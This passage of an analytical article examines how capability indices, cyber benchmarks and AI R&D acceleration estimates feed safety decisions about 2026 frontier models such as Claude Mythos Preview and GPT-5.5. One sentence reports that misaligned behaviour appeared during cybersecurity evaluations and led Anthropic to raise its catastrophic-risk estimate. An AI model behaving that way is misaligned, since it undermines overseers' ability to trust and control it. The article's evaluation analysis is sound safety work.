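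DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to show a larger contrast, lagging by eight months overall but only five in cyber. The two figures come from different institutes, and differences between their tests could explain the whole contrast.

One reason for doubt is that the five-month figure depends on which model DeepSeek V4 Pro is matched with. AISI describes it as comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but Clark, describing the same results, places it between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is the model that CAISI matched with DeepSeek V4 Pro overall. On Clark's reading, the lag on the narrow tasks could be from five to eight months.

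AISI's network results suggest an even longer lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in those tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leader in cyber.

CAISI's results provide a further check, because the same evaluator ran all the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 points in cyber, 16 on PortBench and 17 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so it was about as far behind in cyber as on the other two tests where it did badly. The cyber score is imputed, but it doesn't suggest that cyber was one of the model's strengths.

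The institutes also set different limits on how much work models could do. AISI gave models five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens on its hacking puzzles but used a weighted count, so the two limits aren't directly comparable. The claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro was three months more advanced in cyber than overall is therefore not well supported.

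Estimates of the lag also need regular updating. AISI found that leading open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and warned that the shorter lag for GLM-5.2 didn't predict how quickly such models would match the next leap in capability. GLM-5.3 was an early test. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier, because both could build complete exploits on their own. The paper was written by Anthropic employees, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM.

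Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used many benchmarks instead of one kind of skill and put GLM-5.3's lag slightly higher. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, the company's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 completed none.

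### Claude Mythos Preview: a lead that saturated tests hid

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in cyber skills. It withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release.

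In this case the misleading comparison came from cyber tests, not from a general index. Epoch AI found that it was misleading because some of the published results came from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the tests were nearly saturated, including CyberGym and Cybench (a set of 40 hacking puzzles).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its index, the Cyber-ECI. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Claude Mythos Preview's lead came from newer or harder tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks.

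The two intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't show how much better Claude Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5. Individual tests provide clearer evidence. In CAISI's July table, Claude Mythos Preview led by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, and each score has a standard error of only 1.1 points, so chance can't explain the gap. GPT-5.5's lead of 5 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4 points. On Cooling Tower, a second simulated network from AISI, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and every other model failed all ten. That result also favors Claude Mythos Preview, but it is weak evidence by itself.

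AISI also considered April a turning point, but for both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It described them as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. Because GPT-5.5 was itself a large advance, sceptics' comparison of Mythos Preview with it did not show that little had changed.

#### How the Cyber-ECI works

The general Epoch index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI's current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks and fits them together with the general ones. It then keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and finds the capability score that best fits each model's cyber results alone.

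Epoch AI puts its cyber score, like its other domain scores, on the same scale as its general index. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed cyber scores of 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, 162 for GPT-5.5, 160 for GLM-5.3 and 157 for GPT-5.4. They cautioned that some models' scores came from only a few tests.

A shared scale makes it easy to see whether one model is unusually strong in cyber. It can't show whether cyber ability in general is rising faster than other abilities, because Epoch AI scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If every new model improved twice as fast at cyber-attacks as at everything else, the Cyber-ECI would not show it. Detecting such a change requires the original success rates, such as the number of attacks that models complete.

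The choice of benchmarks limits the index too. Most of the fifteen in the June version measured exploit development, and only one focused on defence. The seven-month lead is therefore mainly a lead in exploit development, even though the name suggests cyber ability as a whole.

#### Finding flaws is harder to measure

The evidence for a leap in finding vulnerabilities is much weaker. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark of this skill, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported a spike in disclosures after the release.

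But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. More searching would have uncovered more flaws even with an older model, so the number of flaws found reflects both the model's ability and the effort spent. A fair test would give an older model the same code and budget.

Users' accounts are mixed. Mozilla rated Claude Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that advanced models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Claude Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

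The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that earlier models already had much of the skill, although recognising a flaw isn't the same as finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Its skill at writing exploits helps with this, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

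#### General scores had risen too

An overall score would have shown that Claude Mythos Preview was a large improvement, which was reason to test it for dangerous skills. On CAISI's tests, it scored 80% on PortBench and 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 60% and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. But those scores could not have shown how large the improvement in exploit development was, or that it exceeded GPT-5.5's.

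### How well overall scores predict dangerous capabilities

There is also evidence that general and hazardous abilities rise together. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared language models' general capability with their results on many safety tests, including WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Models with higher general capability tended to score higher on WMDP, so a general score was a good guide to this kind of hazardous knowledge. However, those models have long been superseded, and WMDP doesn't test whether a model can carry out an attack.

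CAISI's newer results allow a small check using agents. The table compares each model's plain average on seven software, science and mathematics tests with its scores on two cyber tests.

| Model | Average of seven non-cyber tests | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 91.1% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.9% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
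| GLM-5.2 | 82.1% | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The four models rank in the same order on the general average and on ExploitBench, and only the top two swap places on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results support the view that a model that is much better overall is usually more capable in cyber too.

The average on general tests is a poor guide to the size of the gaps between models on cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by only 1.3 points on the general tests but by 16.5 on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.9 points on the general tests and 2.6 on ExploitBench, but by 22 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Several of the general tests are nearly saturated, which narrows the gaps in the average.

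Even a strong correlation leaves room for errors of this kind. Suppose that models' scores on a cyber test have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.9 with their overall scores. The typical error in predicting a cyber score from an overall score is then

20 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.7 points

Kimi K3's shortfall of 6 to 9 points against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is about that size, so it is compatible with a strong link between general and cyber ability. It would be unremarkable if the overall score were used only as a rough guide. But safety evaluators also have to worry about exceptions to the correlation, even if most models follow it.

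Overall scores are especially poor at predicting when a model will complete its first full attack. Irregular reports that every publicly evaluated model still scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Claude Mythos Preview 29.2% and the newer Claude Mythos 5 36.7%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. General indices had been rising long before the first success, but they did not show what level of general ability would be enough to finish an attack with many stages.

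The newest models don't show a clear mismatch between cyber and general ability. Mantell and Stewart give both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 171 in cyber and 169 overall. Epoch AI sets the two scales to the same level, so a typical model should score similarly on both. The small gap still suggests that neither model is unusually strong or weak in cyber for its general ability, but it doesn't show how dangerous their cyber ability is.

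No public case in biology has comparably good data. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a biology test, but it measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models, which reflects a difference in safeguards rather than ability. CAISI's science tests do measure correctness, but they mix biology with physics and chemistry, and every model in its table scores above 90% on one of them. A comparison would need overall scores and results on hazardous biological tasks for the same models, with the outer safeguards switched off, as they were in CAISI's cyber tests.

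## Reporting the number and using it in safety decisions

An evaluator can publish domain scores beside a composite, but each one requires tasks and money, and a score from a very short test may be mostly noise. Educational testing has a criterion for deciding which scores are worth reporting separately.

### When a domain deserves its own line

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, argues that a domain score is worth reporting only if it predicts the test-taker's true domain score better than the total score does. The true domain score is what the test-taker would get if the test had unlimited questions in that domain. The total can easily be the better predictor, because a long test may measure a closely related ability with much less error than a few domain questions do.

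To compare the two predictions, the evaluator calculates what share of the variation in true domain scores each one accounts for. For the domain score, this share is its reliability. For the total, it is

(correlation of the true domain score with the true total)² × reliability of the total

In the earlier example of general and specific skills, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models and 4 points among one year's leaders. Domain-specific skill has a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups. Suppose a long general suite measures general ability with a standard error of 1 point, and a cyber test has 20 tasks with roughly even odds of success, which gives it a standard error of 11 points.

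| Models compared | Cyber score alone | General score alone | Best combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Leaders of one year | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Across all models, the general score predicts cyber ability better than the score from the 20-task cyber test, so the cyber score fails the criterion. It would pass if the test had about 34 tasks. Among the leading models, the 20-task test passes easily because the general score predicts cyber ability even less well, although most of the variation in the test's scores is due to chance.

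The combination in the last column, which Haberman also considers, has the smallest average error but is risky to rely on as a warning. If a model's general ability is average among the leading models and its cyber score is 20 points above their average, the combined estimate puts it only 7 points above. That is the best guess for a typical model with those scores, but safety evaluators are looking for exceptions. Reports should therefore also include the raw cyber score with its margin of error.

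Haberman's criterion also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but for a dangerous capability, an underestimate is usually worse. If a short cyber test fails the criterion, the evaluator should add tasks instead of dropping the score.

Those tasks need to be different from each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with 250 attempts to exploit the Firefox browser, starting from 50 categories of crash. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, so the test amounted to far fewer distinct tasks. Anthropic repeated it without those flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could use four flaws to run its own code, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

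### How Anthropic tracks the pace of progress

A general index is well suited to one safety decision about the speed of AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for models that automate this research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, roughly enough to fit two years of progress into one.

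To watch for such an acceleration, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch index, called the Anthropic ECI or AECI. It uses the same item-response method, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the score of each Claude model that set a new company record against its release date, then fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by that of the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

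For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio depended heavily on where the second line began. If it began at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it began at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

The second figure is sensitive to the announcement date because it covers only two months. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. If Claude Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the score rose by about 8.1 points in two months, or 3.6 times as fast as the trend. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8.

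Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Claude Mythos Preview and was 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error. It doesn't count towards the slope ratio because it scored lower than Claude Mythos Preview. Excluding such models makes sense for measuring how fast the best models are improving, but it leaves very few points to estimate a slope from.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index at each past release with only the data available then. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so few could measure its score precisely.

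Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. If capabilities aren't improving faster, AI is presumably not speeding up their improvement. But AI assistance could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as slower growth in computing power. If the ratio rises, Anthropic still has to find out why.

In April, it gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

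- Staff said in interviews that the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview came from human research, without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work of earlier models, which helped to build Claude Mythos Preview, and not what the new model itself can contribute.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that progress would less than double, and that a doubling would take about ten times as much added productivity.
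- When Anthropic checked early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own, its contributions turned out to be smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic kept the details confidential. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, based on employees' daily use, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. The index was a reason to consider whether there was acceleration, but it wasn't enough to determine the answer.

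In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had also relied on a staff survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the report, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

By September, the estimates were rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the later card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models.

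### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a speedup factor near 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. The AECI results behind this estimate also vary.

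| Analysis of AECI scores | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate's interval covers only statistical error. The designer's choices add more uncertainty, as in other composite scores, and here the lowest estimate they produce is almost no acceleration. To explain why the figure is lower when all developers are included, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

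Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is slightly less than double, but the uncertainty is far larger than the difference. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the same assessment and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

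Other readers doubted that AI was the cause. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own acceleration, which also appears in the public Epoch index, could be the same change a year later. This reading has some support from Epoch AI, which found that reasoning models in general had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

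dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found another plausible fit. The introduction of the Mythos models produced a jump, after which scores rose 1.63 times as fast as before. On that account, part of the apparent acceleration was a single step up in capability, which doesn't imply that progress will continue at the same speed.

AECI scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, since they show only that capability rose and when. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The attribution to AI therefore depends largely on METR's judgement. METR was better placed than its critics to judge this, but it described the 80% figure as substantially uncertain.

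The disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording matters near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate with an interval would have shown readers that the true figure could be above or below 2.

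News coverage can remove qualifications too. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding was about well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how it relates to less clearly defined work.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's assessment. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and found it substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's system card again treated the threshold as not crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9 from a few days before.

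### When a model can inherit an earlier assessment

Developers also use overall capability to decide how much new assessment a model needs. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an updated risk analysis for a model that is significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic argued that the model did not advance the capability frontier, so its assessment of a more capable earlier model still applied.

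This argument is reasonable for automated research, where Anthropic expects dramatic acceleration to require very broad abilities or extreme specialised skills that staff would notice. It is much weaker for a danger that depends on one domain. In the example of one year's leaders, suppose a new model is 2 points below the earlier one in general ability. Because each model also has specific skills, the new one still has a 43% chance of being better in any given domain, and an 81% chance of being better in at least one of three. At 15 points below, these chances fall to 9% and 25%. An overall score can therefore support the argument only if the gap is large.

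Domain tests are a better check. Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least 17 points below Claude Mythos Preview on both of CAISI's cyber tests, so on this evidence it was less capable in cyber as well as overall.

Anthropic's system cards also include domain tests. The biology tests for Claude Mythos Preview included attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model and trials of how much it helped people write virology protocols. The cyber tests were the Firefox test, Cybench and CyberGym. The model solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic used, so Cybench couldn't measure the limit of its ability. On CyberGym it scored 83%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

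A model that scores lower in every domain than an already released model isn't always safe to release, because a safety assessment also depends on who has access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its cyber skills, and did not block their risky requests. A less capable model could still be too dangerous for general release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public with stricter safeguards and limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. A capability index would give both the same score if no safeguard interfered with the test.

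A model's capability also doesn't determine how it will behave. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It did so because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a higher capability score.

### The European test and domain thresholds

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a stricter version of the inheritance argument. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which reduces the need for outside evaluation. It must make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyber-attack or loss of control. The main conditions are:

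- The reference model has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or was on the market before the code appeared.
- The new model creates no materially different risk scenarios.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or an increase too small to add material risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour, access or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk.

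The benchmark condition is a dominance rule, so a large deficit on one test can't make up for a lead on another. GPT-5.5 is an example of how this differs from comparing overall scores. It was slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview on CAISI's general tests and far behind on ExploitBench, but 5 points ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If one company had made both models and Mythos Preview qualified as a reference, GPT-5.5 would fail the benchmark condition for cyber unless the company could dismiss the 5-point lead as error.

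With many benchmarks, a dominance rule becomes very hard to satisfy. If two models are equally capable and the developer runs ten independent tests, the new model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lower on all ten. The allowance for error prevents some of these false alarms, but people can dispute how large it should be, and developers have an incentive to run few tests. Setting the tests and margins in advance would reduce both problems.

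Comparisons with earlier models can't show when a capability becomes dangerous, so developers set thresholds for separate domains. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

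Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" for several domains, including cyber-attack, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches one of the levels for AI research when it has been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. A measure such as AECI is relevant to this level but provides almost no evidence about the others.

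The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under all three companies' frameworks, crossing a threshold in one domain matters even if the model's results are low in the others.

### A model report for one agent

A report on an agent should present these results side by side without merging them. The table does this for GPT-6 Astra, using published results from September and October 2026.

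| Item | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Index and interval | 57 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, with a margin of error of about 3 points |
| Rank | Second when version 5 appeared, 1 point behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Weights | 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general tests, with no web browsing or games |
| Capability profile | Shell 57.9%, web 91.5%, database 63.9%, games 62.7% |
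| Best environment | Games, 32.5 points ahead of the next model in OpenAI's table |
| Weakest environment | Web, 0.7 points ahead on a nearly saturated test |
| Harness and settings | Highest score at any reasoning effort; standard harness for games, where a different harness gives 99.9% |
| Missing results | Rivals lack 7 of the 24 scores in OpenAI's table, and outsiders can't check its database test |
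| Conflicting evidence | At least 7.7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Argo-Bench, a public database test |

The index has an approximate standard error of 1.7 points, which assumes that each test's tasks are a random sample of similar tasks and that the agent has about a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A 1-point difference between two models therefore doesn't establish which is better.

The agent's best environment is the one where it leads the next model by the most, and its weakest is the one where it leads by the least. If we compared percentages instead, the shell would look like GPT-6 Astra's weakest environment, but it leads there too, and its score is low mainly because the test is hard. A buyer may care more about the lowest success rate on their own kind of work, which they can find in the capability profile.

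Dangerous domains need a separate section of the report. For an OpenAI model, that section could compare the evidence with the "High" thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Domain | Evidence to report | What the "High" threshold means |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Number of full exploits and completed network attacks, with the number of attempts | The model automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real attacks |
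| Biology and chemistry | Results on hazardous tasks, and trials of how much the model helps novices | The model meaningfully helps someone with basic training to create a known threat |
| AI self-improvement | Research tasks completed, and the pace of progress with its interval | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |

The evaluator should run the capability tests with outer safeguards switched off and report separately how well the safeguards work. Each row also needs a verdict, the date, and the name of whoever made it. If the evaluator ran no suitable test, the verdict should be "not assessed", even if the model's overall score is low.

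Epoch AI's cyber score can serve as background, but it doesn't show whether the model can complete an attack that would cross OpenAI's threshold.
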